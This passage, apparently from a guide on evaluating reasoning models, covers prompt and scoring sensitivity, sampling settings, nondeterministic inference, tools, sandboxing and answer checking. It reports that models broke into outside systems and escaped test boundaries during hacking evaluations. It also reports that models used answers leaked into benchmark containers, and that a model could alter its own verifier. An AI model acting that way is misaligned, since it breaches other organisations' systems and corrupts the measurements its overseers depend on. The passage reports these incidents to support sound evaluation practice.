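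Evidence on models that reason at length before answering is more reassuring. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight such models from 2025 a set of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another described an expert and a method to follow, and a third required only the letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three. A formal equivalence test showed that accuracy for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two points across the prompts, but both models answered about 98% of the questions correctly, which left little room for a prompt to help.

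The two smallest models are more informative because they scored around 57% and 63%. Their accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points between prompts, although the results were too noisy to show that the prompts work equally well. One of these models had risen from 53% to 70% between prompts on a separate test of only 77 questions, but that difference disappeared on the larger set. Models that reason can still be sensitive to some prompt changes, however. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from damaged wording fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

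### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Karmakar and Chatterjee traced one large prompt effect mostly to their own scorer. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, measured accuracy fell from between 71% and 90% to between 10% and 20%. The scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but the models now put it elsewhere. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the loss. Run settings can also lower scores in a way that looks like a prompt effect. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from about 92% to 27% with a free-form prompt because the model reached its token limit before answering.

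Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of this kind. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each, and compared two ways of scoring. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, without reading a written answer. This can go wrong when a template requires the response to begin with "I have chosen option", because the model is then unlikely to start with the option's letter. The other method used a language model as a judge to compare the written response with the reference answer.

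With the conventional method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues also measured how well the rankings of four open models agreed across templates, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The judge raised average agreement from 0.30 to 0.92.

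This comparison changes both the scoring method and what is scored, since the judge reads a written answer and the conventional method uses probabilities. It therefore does not show that a benchmark needs a language model as its judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional method extracted the written answer and tested whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference. Agreement between rankings was 0.96 with either method. This is encouraging for generated benchmarks, whose verifiers can usually check answers in the same way. A judge also needs its own prompt, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that small changes to that prompt shift the scores. Matching an answer to a reference is probably less sensitive to such changes than grading on a scale, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from a second judge.

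Su and colleagues appear to have scored their open models by probabilities, so the objection applies to their main figures but not to their GPT-4o result, which came from written answers. GPT-4o scored 33.0% with a question mark as the separator and 78.6% with an at sign. The team wrote a new filter to extract GPT-4o's answers because the standard one failed, and the new filter may have contributed to the lowest scores. Without the two worst separators, the gap was still almost 18 points.

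Hua and colleagues' data show that some sensitivity to the prompt template remains after careful scoring. Human annotators marked responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict, right or wrong, was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

If each of the 12 templates had an independent 2.6% chance of producing an odd result, all 12 would agree on only about 73% of questions. The experiment also doesn't measure how much answers would vary between ordinary runs of one prompt, because the models always chose the most probable next token. Still, results on individual questions can change while the average stays stable, a distinction that *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) draws between "local" and "global" variance. Rankings of the four open models also varied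 on GPQA, with an agreement of 0.50 even when the judge was used.

Hua and colleagues make a strong case that the scoring method causes many of the largest swings in average scores. In their results, the prompt still has a smaller effect, which matters most for hard questions and for models with similar scores. None of the seven models they tested was a reasoning model, so Ku's results are a better guide to how reasoning models behave.

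### One prompt, the best prompt or an average

Giving every model the same fixed prompt is the easiest choice to reproduce, but it compares the models only on that exact text, which may suit one model better than another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when challenged. Moving an instruction to answer with only a letter from the challenge into the original question made Qwen2.5-3B abandon correct answers 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The test had only 36 questions, but the difference between the two shifts was statistically significant.

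Choosing the best prompt for each model measures how well the model can do when its prompt is carefully worded. The evaluator has to put the same effort into every model's prompt and score the chosen prompt on new cases. Otherwise, luck can inflate the score. Suppose 12 prompts are equally good and a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 cases with any of them. If the results are independent, the best of the 12 will score about 58% on average. A generator can easily supply the new cases needed to avoid this.

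A model's average score over several prompts estimates how well it does when the wording is not known in advance, but the estimate depends on which wordings the evaluator includes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting "reliable capability" and "latent capability" beside the average. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 cases under every wording, another 20 under half of the wordings, and the last 20 under none. Its reliable capability is 60%, its average is 70%, and its latent capability is 80%. Latent capability tends to rise as the evaluator adds wordings, since each one gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

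For most comparisons of reasoning models, a sensible default is to use the same prompt wording for every model, placed in each model's own chat format. Running the same cases with a few other wordings shows whether the ranking depends on the wording.

### Reasoning and following instructions

A model earns a point only if it solves the case and writes the answer in a form that the verifier can read. Leaving false acceptances aside,

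P(point) = P(correct) × P(readable | correct)

where the second factor is the chance that a correct answer is readable. A model that solves 90% of cases but follows the answer format only 80% of the time scores 72%. One that solves 75% and always follows the format scores 75% and ranks higher, although it is worse at the puzzles.

In an extreme example, *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found that Phi-3 models of different sizes scored close to 0% on MMLU and a harder version of it when the prompt used unfamiliar labels for the options. Random guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25%, so a score near zero suggests that the models failed to use the labels, not just that they lacked knowledge. Instructions about the reasoning itself are even riskier, because *ReasonIF* (2025) found that reasoning models often fail to follow them. A template for a reasoning benchmark should therefore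 put its format requirements on the final answer.

Training can also improve the second factor. In their experiments on the number of training tasks, Li and colleagues used the same template for training and evaluation and penalized malformed responses during training, so some of the improvement they measured could have come from learning the format.

Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones makes the two abilities easier to tell apart. In the example above, the first model would have 72 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 20 unreadable ones per 100 cases. Its score is 72%, but its true rate of solving the puzzles could be anywhere from 72% to 92%.

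## Running the model under fixed conditions

The same model can give different responses to the same prompt. It writes one token at a time, computing a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The inference software, which runs the model, turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, which researchers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and less probable tokens come up more often as the temperature rises. Another setting, top_p, restricts the draw to the most probable tokens, for instance those that together hold 95% of the probability. The draws have their own random seed, separate from the case generator's, and an evaluator has to record both.

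Anyone who wants to repeat a run also needs to know the other conditions:

| Condition | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | exact version | one name can cover several versions |
| Sampling | temperature, top_p, random seed | they decide which token comes next |
| Token limit | maximum length, including reasoning | a response that reaches it may lack an answer |
| Reasoning effort | level or token budget | more reasoning can raise the score |
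| Tools | which ones, with what limits | a program can do work the model would otherwise do |
| Attempts | number per case, and how they combine | the best of several beats the average |
| Retries | which failures lead to a new request | a retry can become an extra attempt |
| Inference software | name, version, options | versions may calculate differently |
| Numerical precision | number format | shorter formats round more |
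| Hardware | type and number of processors, batch size | they affect the order of additions |

Retry rules are easy to overlook. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each case. If the software resends the prompt once after a wrong answer and keeps the better result, the expected score is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, assuming the attempts are independent.

Published scores often come from runs under very different conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the settings used for the AIME 2024 results of 21 open reasoning models from 2025 or shortly before. Among the settings that developers had stated, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and runs per score from 1 to 64.

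### How far the settings move a score

To find out how much such differences matter, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another American contest. They varied one condition at a time:

| Condition | Range tried | Largest reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 seeds | 15 points |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
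| top_p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | 5 computing clusters | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 2 programs | 4.5 points |

Scores varied most between seeds on the two contests, which have only 30 and 40 problems. AIME has 30, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but its main results table lists 3.2 to 7.7 points for the same nine models on AIME 2024. The 15 points are more plausibly the difference between a model's best and worst runs.

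Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Higher top_p values also improved accuracy, without making the scores less stable. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend tuning both settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. As with choosing the best prompt, the tuning should use different cases from the final evaluation.

Chance probably explains part of the hardware result. The paper's standard procedure averages AIME scores over ten seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 6 points, the standard deviation of a ten-run average is about 1.9. The best and worst averages from five identical clusters would then typically differ by more than 4 points. The gaps of 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B are larger, but they are the most extreme examples.

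The software comparison is even smaller. One model scored 26.6% with both programs, and the other scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score covers 90 answers from three runs of 30 problems, so the second model's gap is four answers. The two programs may also use different prompt templates and extraction methods, so the comparison does not isolate the model run.

Uniform conditions changed some conclusions. The Open-RS developers had reported that their three models scored 10 to 15 points higher than the model they started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of the four models ten times under the same procedure, the Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, and the starting model averaged 28.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant.

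### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature 0 removes the random draws, but it does not guarantee identical output, because computers round numbers. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

In the first line, 1004 rounds down to 1000 twice, so both 4s are lost. In the second, the 4s are added first to make 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. Addition on a computer is therefore not associative, meaning the grouping of the terms can change the sum.

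Language models calculate in binary and round the results. Many run in BF16, a 16-bit format that stores only 7 bits of a number's fractional part, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that 1.00012 becomes exactly 1 in BF16.

Producing a token involves many long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its cores. How it divides them can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, two cores share the sum and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). When it holds four requests, there are enough sums for each core to work on whole ones, so a single core calculates the same request's sum as ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits.

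Such a difference matters when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the model continued from different text after that.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that output varies mostly because the server's batch size changes, not because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also return the same responses, but a user controls only one of those requests. The batch size changes from moment to moment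 with everyone else's traffic.

Thinking Machines Lab prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The worst affected was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose scores had these standard deviations across the 12 set-ups:

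| Number format | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
| FP16 | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 | 0 points | 0.12 points |

FP16 is another 16-bit format, with 10 bits for the fractional part. Nine points on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH-500, more than 90% of the BF16 responses diverged at some point, against 2.2% with FP32, but the score hardly changed. Most of the divergences must have left the final answer the same or cancelled each other out in the score.

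Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, averaging AIME scores over many runs on each of six set-ups. For the same model in BF16, the six averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. In FP32 the figures were 1.2 and 0.7. Ordinary sampling would produce about as much spread, although Yuan and colleagues attribute much of it to limited precision. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of this model, which implies about 1.6 for averages of 16 runs and 0.8 for 64. On this evidence, rounding prevents an exact replay and makes a single greedy run unreliable, but has little effect on an average over many runs.

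### What identical output costs

Using FP32 throughout is the simplest remedy, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses still diverged.

Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. With these routines, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that adding batch invariance to SGLang, a widely used inference program, made runs 34%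 slower on average. SGLang also accepts a random seed for each request, so responses can repeat at temperatures above 0.

Work from 2026 shows that the slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the workload. In *LLM-42* (2026), when a request requiring deterministic output joined ten ordinary ones, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another inference program. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its own deterministic routines made responses only about 1.8% slower. These figures come from different models, machines and measures of speed, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

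Zhao and colleagues' own system, CoRun, keeps the fast routines and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the responses in a batch of constant size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The method suits benchmark runs, where hundreds of requests can be queued, but wastes most of its computation when only a few are active. Zhao and colleagues prove that the output repeats if the routines behave as assumed, but their practical test generated at most eight tokens per prompt, too few to detect a difference as late as the one in the responses about Feynman, which began at the 103rd token.

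A deterministic mode does not guarantee identical logits. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the modes in vLLM and SGLang by comparing logits bit for bit while varying the batch size, how the software divided up the prompt, and whether it reused earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic set-ups passed every comparison. With Gemma 3-4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind, and one vLLM set-up matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, up from 70 in vLLM's ordinary mode. This test is stricter than comparing responses, because a mismatch in logits need not change the chosen token. Vosti, the team's own inference program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but ran more slowly than the ordinary modes.

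Even a proven guarantee applies only to one configuration. CoRun's guarantee does not cover other hardware, software versions or number formats, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists driver updates among the changes that can alter the arithmetic. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. For a benchmark, averaging several runs is usually a better use of computing time than running deterministically, and saved responses can be rescored exactly with almost no computation.

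### Truncated, refused and missing responses

Some requests never produce a complete answer. The response may reach the token limit, the model may refuse, the evaluator's time limit may expire, or the server may return an error. Suppose a run of 100 cases ends with 70 correct answers, 10 wrong ones, 8 truncated responses, 3 refusals, 4 timeouts and 5 service errors. The score depends on which of these stay in the denominator:

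| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every case | 70 / 100 | 70.0% |
| Leave out service errors | 70 / 95 | 73.7% |
| Leave out everything without a complete answer | 70 / 80 | 87.5% |

A refusal should normally count as a failure because it is a response from the model. A truncated response should too, if the evaluator announced the token limit as part of the test. A service error is not evidence about the model's ability, so the evaluator should resend the same request, up to a preset number of times. If errors persist, the evaluator should report how many there were and the score with and without them.

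Timeouts are harder to classify, because either a slow server or a very long response can cause them. Excluding them is likely to inflate the model's score, because the responses that time out will tend to be long. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses were more often wrong, even among those that finished well short of the limit.

Evaluators also have to choose a token limit. In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues let each model use its own maximum, which measures what the model can do with all the tokens available to it. Setting the same limit for every model compares them on equal token budgets but penalizes those that write long responses. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lowering the limit reduced accuracy, and that responses close to 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. BeyondBench flags any response that uses more than 85% of the available tokens but still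 scores it, which helps readers see whether a low score reflects faulty answers or too few tokens.

### With and without tools

Tools can change a score more than any sampling setting. Srivastava and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on BeyondBench without tools, with code execution, and with a calculator and web search as well. The averages over the easy, medium and hard tasks were:

| Model | No tools | Code execution | All tools |
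|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 79.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 77.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 57.7% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% | 71.1% | 74.3% |

The gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 shrinks from almost 29 points without tools to less than 2 with all of them. A model that solves a Sudoku in text has to keep track of the grid, notice contradictions and go back when a guess fails. With code execution, it can write a short program to do the search or call a solver like those BeyondBench uses to find the answers. The score then measures whether the model recognizes the problem, writes working code and reports the output correctly. This is useful to know if the system will have tools in practice, but it is a different ability from working through the search.

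GPT-5-nano gained 24 points when it received the calculator and web search in addition to code execution. This is puzzling because web search adds almost nothing on BeyondBench, and a calculator should add little for a model that can already run programs.

Mixing scores from runs with and without tools can reverse a ranking. BeyondBench's leaderboard lists the GPT-5 models' results with tools. On the hard tasks, GPT-5 scores 71.7%, 12 points ahead of the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, at 59.4%. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the leading commercial models may owe their advantage to factors beyond size, possibly including tools. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 50.3%, 9 points behind GPT-OSS-120B. The leaderboard's note mentions tools only for the GPT-5 family, so the comparison without them appears fairer. A benchmark that allows tools should publish those results as a separate score and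 record the tools' versions and limits, including any network access.

### Models behind a company's interface

An evaluator who downloads an open model can fix every condition in the list. With a hosted model, the evaluator sends prompts to a company's servers and controls only the settings the company exposes, which may include reasoning effort, token limit and sometimes temperature. The company chooses the hardware, number format and inference software, and other customers' traffic affects the batch size. The company may also add instructions or safety filters that the evaluator cannot see.

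The model behind a general name may change from one month to the next. A dated version name is safer, but the evaluator still has to trust that the company has not altered the system around the model. Once the company withdraws that version, nobody outside the company can repeat the run.

In principle, an evaluator can check which model produced a response. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, propose giving an identical copy of the model the prompt and the first part of the response, then testing whether it continues in the same way. In their experiment, generating a 792-token response took 32 seconds, and checking its last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds. However, the method requires the same model, hardware and software as the original run, and an outside evaluator of a hosted model has none of these.

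For a hosted model, the evaluator can save every request and response with its date and any version information the server returns. Running the same set of, say, 200 cases at the beginning and end of the evaluation gives some warning if the service has changed. Different wording is not evidence of a change, since a fixed model can produce 80 versions of one response. A fall from 80% to 60% correct would be far too large to be due to chance, but a fall to 77% could be. If the evaluator is comparing several hosted models, interleaving their requests over the same period makes it less likely that a temporary fault affects only one of them.

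## Isolating the model, the answers and the scoring code

A benchmark that only compares the text of a reply with a stored answer needs little isolation, because nothing in the reply is executed. Isolation is essential when the model answers with a program, uses tools, or writes an expression that the verifier evaluates.

Whether a Game24 verifier needs a sandbox depends on how it evaluates the model's expression. If it passes the expression straight to Python, even the short answer `9**9**9` could block it for a long time, because the result has about 370 million digits. A small parser that accepts only whole numbers, brackets and the four basic operations avoids this danger without a sandbox. A verifier that has to run whole programs still needs one.

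### What a sandbox controls

A sandbox limits the damage harmful code can do, fixes the software versions, caps time and memory, and keeps the answers and the scoring code out of the model's reach. The software version alone can change a verdict. For example, Python 3 correctly evaluates `77 / (65 - 43) * 8` as 28, but Python 2 drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so it gets 3 × 8, or 24, and a verifier running on it would reject the correct answer.

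The simplest form of isolation is a subprocess, a separate program that the evaluation software starts and can stop. The evaluation in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) runs model-written code this way, with a five-second limit per test. The evaluation software keeps running if the code crashes or never finishes, but an ordinary subprocess can still read the user's files and connect to the internet.

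A container has its own files and installed software but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which isolates it more strongly, but it starts more slowly and uses more computing resources. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test of models that operate desktop software, uses containers because they are faster to start and need fewer resources. Each one starts in under 20 seconds, and a server with 16 GB of memory can run about 15 at once.

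*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs contest programs in a stricter sandbox, which cuts off the network, removes administrator rights and lets a program write only to its working directory. The sandbox also checks each request to the operating system against a list of permitted ones, which has 78 entries for C and C++ and 312 for Python. Such rules can affect verdicts, because a correct program fails if it makes a harmless request that is not on the list. Of 8,234 problems, 7,058 passed their public tests in this sandbox and 6,851 in Firejail, a general-purpose alternative, which is a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

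Sandboxing doesn't fix problems in other parts of a benchmark. A Game24 verifier that never checks which numbers an answer uses will still accept `28` inside a container, and a sandbox can't make an impossible case solvable. The model's responses also still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that scores on a software-repair benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

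### One run from start to finish

To run a shortest-path case from Reasoning Gym with code execution allowed, the evaluator first starts a clean environment from a saved image. *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark on analysing recordings of brain activity, uses a fresh container for every case, so files left over from one case cannot affect the next.

The model then receives only the prompt and the permitted tools. It must not have access to the stored case, which contains a shortest route. The generator and the random seed must also be kept from it, because a model with both could recreate the case and its answer. If the model could access the verifier, it could change its own score, so the verifier must be out of reach too.

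Sending requests to the model from outside the sandbox, as Inspect does, helps isolate the sandbox. One of BrainBench's two set-ups does this, so its container needs neither network access nor the API key for the model's service. The other sends them from inside, so its container needs network access. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times models at desktop tasks, puts the software that runs the model in one sandbox and the desktop in another.

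When the model finishes or reaches a limit, the evaluator copies out the answer and the log, destroys the environment, and scores the saved answer elsewhere. If the verifier later turns out to be faulty, the evaluator can rescore the saved answer.

### When the answers are within reach

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how leaving answers in the environment affects scores. In SWE-Bench-Pro, models repair real software, and the benchmark's public containers still held material that revealed the intended repairs. When the researchers removed this material and ran the models again, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's from 59.9% to 56.6%. The scores of most of the other commercial models changed by about a percentage point or less.

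The paper's introduction puts the inflation at up to 6.9%, but its results for open models include a larger drop. Without the leak, Qwen3-Coder Next fell by 14.4 points, from 57.8% to 43.4%, and went from almost 4 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 11 points behind. Giving every model the same leaky container does not make the comparison fair, because only some models come across the answers while exploring the files.

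A sandbox also has to keep the model away from systems outside the test. In July 2026 OpenAI said that one of its own models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) explains that the breach happened during a test of hacking ability, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. OpenAI separately reported that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by outside partners and reached the public internet. Puzzles give a model less reason to break into outside systems than hacking tests do, but an evaluator who relies on the network being off should still confirm from inside the sandbox that connections fail.

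### Scoring outside or inside the model's environment

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) use both arrangements in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from professional work. Each task runs in a virtual machine with separate directories for input files, software, output and reference answers. The model can write only to the output directory and cannot access the reference answers.

For 88.5% of the published task types, the evaluator's own computer does the scoring. For example, it copies a finished spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and compares the cells with stored values. Sun and colleagues prefer this arrangement because the scoring code is easier to review and anyone with the saved files can run it again.

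The other 11.5% need software that is hard to move, such as licensed engineering programs. After the model stops, the evaluator copies a checking program into the virtual machine the model used, runs it there and reads the printed result. The model may have altered that machine, even by accident. Starting a second machine from the original image and copying in only the model's output would remove that risk, but it would require another machine and perhaps another licence.

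Most of the benchmark's scoring functions also return 0 if a reference file is missing. This prevents a faulty set-up from inflating a score, but it records the evaluator's mistake as the model's failure. Stopping the scoring with an error message would be safer.

If a model's answer is a program, scoring it on the evaluator's computer is unsafe unless that computer has a sandbox. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the program that manages the evaluation from those that test the answers to its 98 secure-coding tasks. A central controller sends the prompts, collects the answers and calculates the scores. It passes each answer to a validator for its programming language, which inserts the code into a fresh copy of the project, then compiles and tests it in a container. An answer that damages its container cannot affect the controller or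 the next test.

Despite this separation, the model can still receive information about its errors. If an answer fails its functional tests, the controller sends the error messages to the model and asks for a repair, up to three times by default. The result then measures how well the model writes code with feedback, rather than its success on the first attempt.

A fresh copy also discards whatever else the model changed. A program that depends on a package the model installed during the run may work in the model's environment and fail in the validator's. The prompt should therefore state which files the evaluator will keep and which packages will be available.

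### How memory and processors change scores

Resource limits can change scores by more than the gaps between leading models. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling software and fitting statistical models. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the model under six configurations, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no cap, and it scored 6 points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement.

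The strict configuration stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its allocation, so a brief peak in memory use could end a run. Infrastructure errors, including these, affected 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the allowance cut them to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of the runs that this saved from an error were going to fail anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because the model could now use methods that needed more resources than the cap had allowed. On one task, some models start by installing a large collection of statistics packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any code. Others write the calculation themselves and need much less memory.

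Gupta and colleagues removed the same benchmark's memory and time limits for 13 commercial models. All 13 scored higher, by between 0.7 and 11.9 points. Five of them show the range:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
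| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the individual gains are uncertain. Removing the limits can still change the gap between models a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 falls from 9.4 points to 1.4. Most of the improvement came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out. Gupta and colleagues name five, and solving five more of the 89 tasks adds 5.6 points.

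These tasks are unusually demanding. When Anthropic gave models five times the usual memory on 227 problems from SWE-bench, another software-repair benchmark, the score rose by only 1.54 points. The effect is probably even smaller for a puzzle that needs only a short search program, and a sandbox's memory has no effect on a model that answers in text without tools.

The processor matters most when a benchmark scores a program's speed. Vaughan (2026) describes a test of 740 such tasks on four types of cloud computer. The reference improvements were supposed to make the programs faster, but they did so on all four types for only 461 tasks.

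An evaluator should publish the hardware and resource limits with the score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which also scores speed, gives the exact processor model, four or eight cores per task, 4 to 32 GiB of memory, and a limit of eight hours per run. Anthropic recommends stating both the amount of memory that the system guarantees and the higher amount at which it stops the container.

### How a timeout can reject a correct answer

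Without a time limit, one endless loop could hold up a whole evaluation. But a limit can make a correct program fail. For example, a program that finds the shortest route in 8 seconds passes under a 10-second limit. If the evaluator runs several programs at once and each takes 50% longer, the same program needs 12 seconds and fails.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, took contest programs that had exceeded their time or memory limits and gave them 100 times as long to run. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test, depending on how the team had trained the model and whether it could use tools. Another 5% to 14% ran out of memory, a problem that the original timeout had hidden. Speed is part of the task in a programming contest, but if a reasoning benchmark's prompt does not mention a time limit, failing a slow but correct program is a false rejection.

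Evaluators also differ in how they treat unfinished runs. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark about proposed changes to a mathematics library, marks a coding agent's answer as invalid if time runs out and does not recover partial output. *Agents' Last Exam* stops the model after five hours and scores whatever is in the output directory. The 3.8% of runs that reached this limit scored an average of 20.7 out of 100, so giving them all zero would have lowered the overall average by about 0.8 points.

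The log should record why each answer failed. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), the grader for one set of problems had no separate label for crashes. A rerun of 300 failures it had labelled as wrong answers found 170 crashes, 128 wrong answers and two slow runs. The model's answer may cause a crash, but so can a missing package or too little memory.

Known correct answers help in setting time limits. *PROBE* (2026), a programming benchmark, sets its limit at three times what its slowest reference solution takes on its longest test. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), which asks for formal proofs about low-level code, times each human-written proof over three runs before setting a limit, because the same proof can take longer when the computer is busy.

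With a generated benchmark, evaluators can run known solutions through the whole sandbox before testing any model. If a correct solution fails, the set-up is at fault. Gupta and colleagues found that three of the 731 SWE-Bench-Pro tasks always failed on their cloud service because of assumptions about the environment, which lowered every model's score by about 0.4 points.

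## Comparing an answer with a reference

If a case has only one right answer, the generator can store it as a reference, and the verifier can compare each response with it. The verifier usually does this in four steps. It extracts the final answer from the response, then normalises it by removing differences in writing that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces. It then parses the remaining text into a number or an expression and tests whether this equals the reference. An error at any of these steps can make the verifier mark a correct answer wrong.

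### From response to verdict

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and four responses give it in different forms. The verifier in this example extracts the contents of the last LaTeX box or, if there is no box, the text after "The answer is". It then deletes spaces and rewrites LaTeX fractions with a slash.

| End of the response | After extraction | After normalisation | Same text as `1/2`? | Same number as 1/2? |
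|---|---|---|---|---|
| `The answer is 1/2` | `1/2` | `1/2` | yes | yes |
| `The answer is 0.5` | `0.5` | `0.5` | no | yes |
| `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | `1/2` | yes | yes |
| `The answer is 0.5.` | `0.5.` | `0.5.` | no | no, because it is not a valid number |

A verifier that only compares strings accepts two of the four answers. A numerical test also accepts `0.5`, but it still rejects `0.5.` because the answer includes the full stop from the end of the sentence.

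Normalisation should remove a full stop at the end of an answer, but not every full stop, because that would turn 0.5 into 05, which most programs read as 5. Deleting commas makes "10,000" readable as a number, but it also turns the list "1,3" into 13, so a wrong answer of 13 would match a reference of "1,3".

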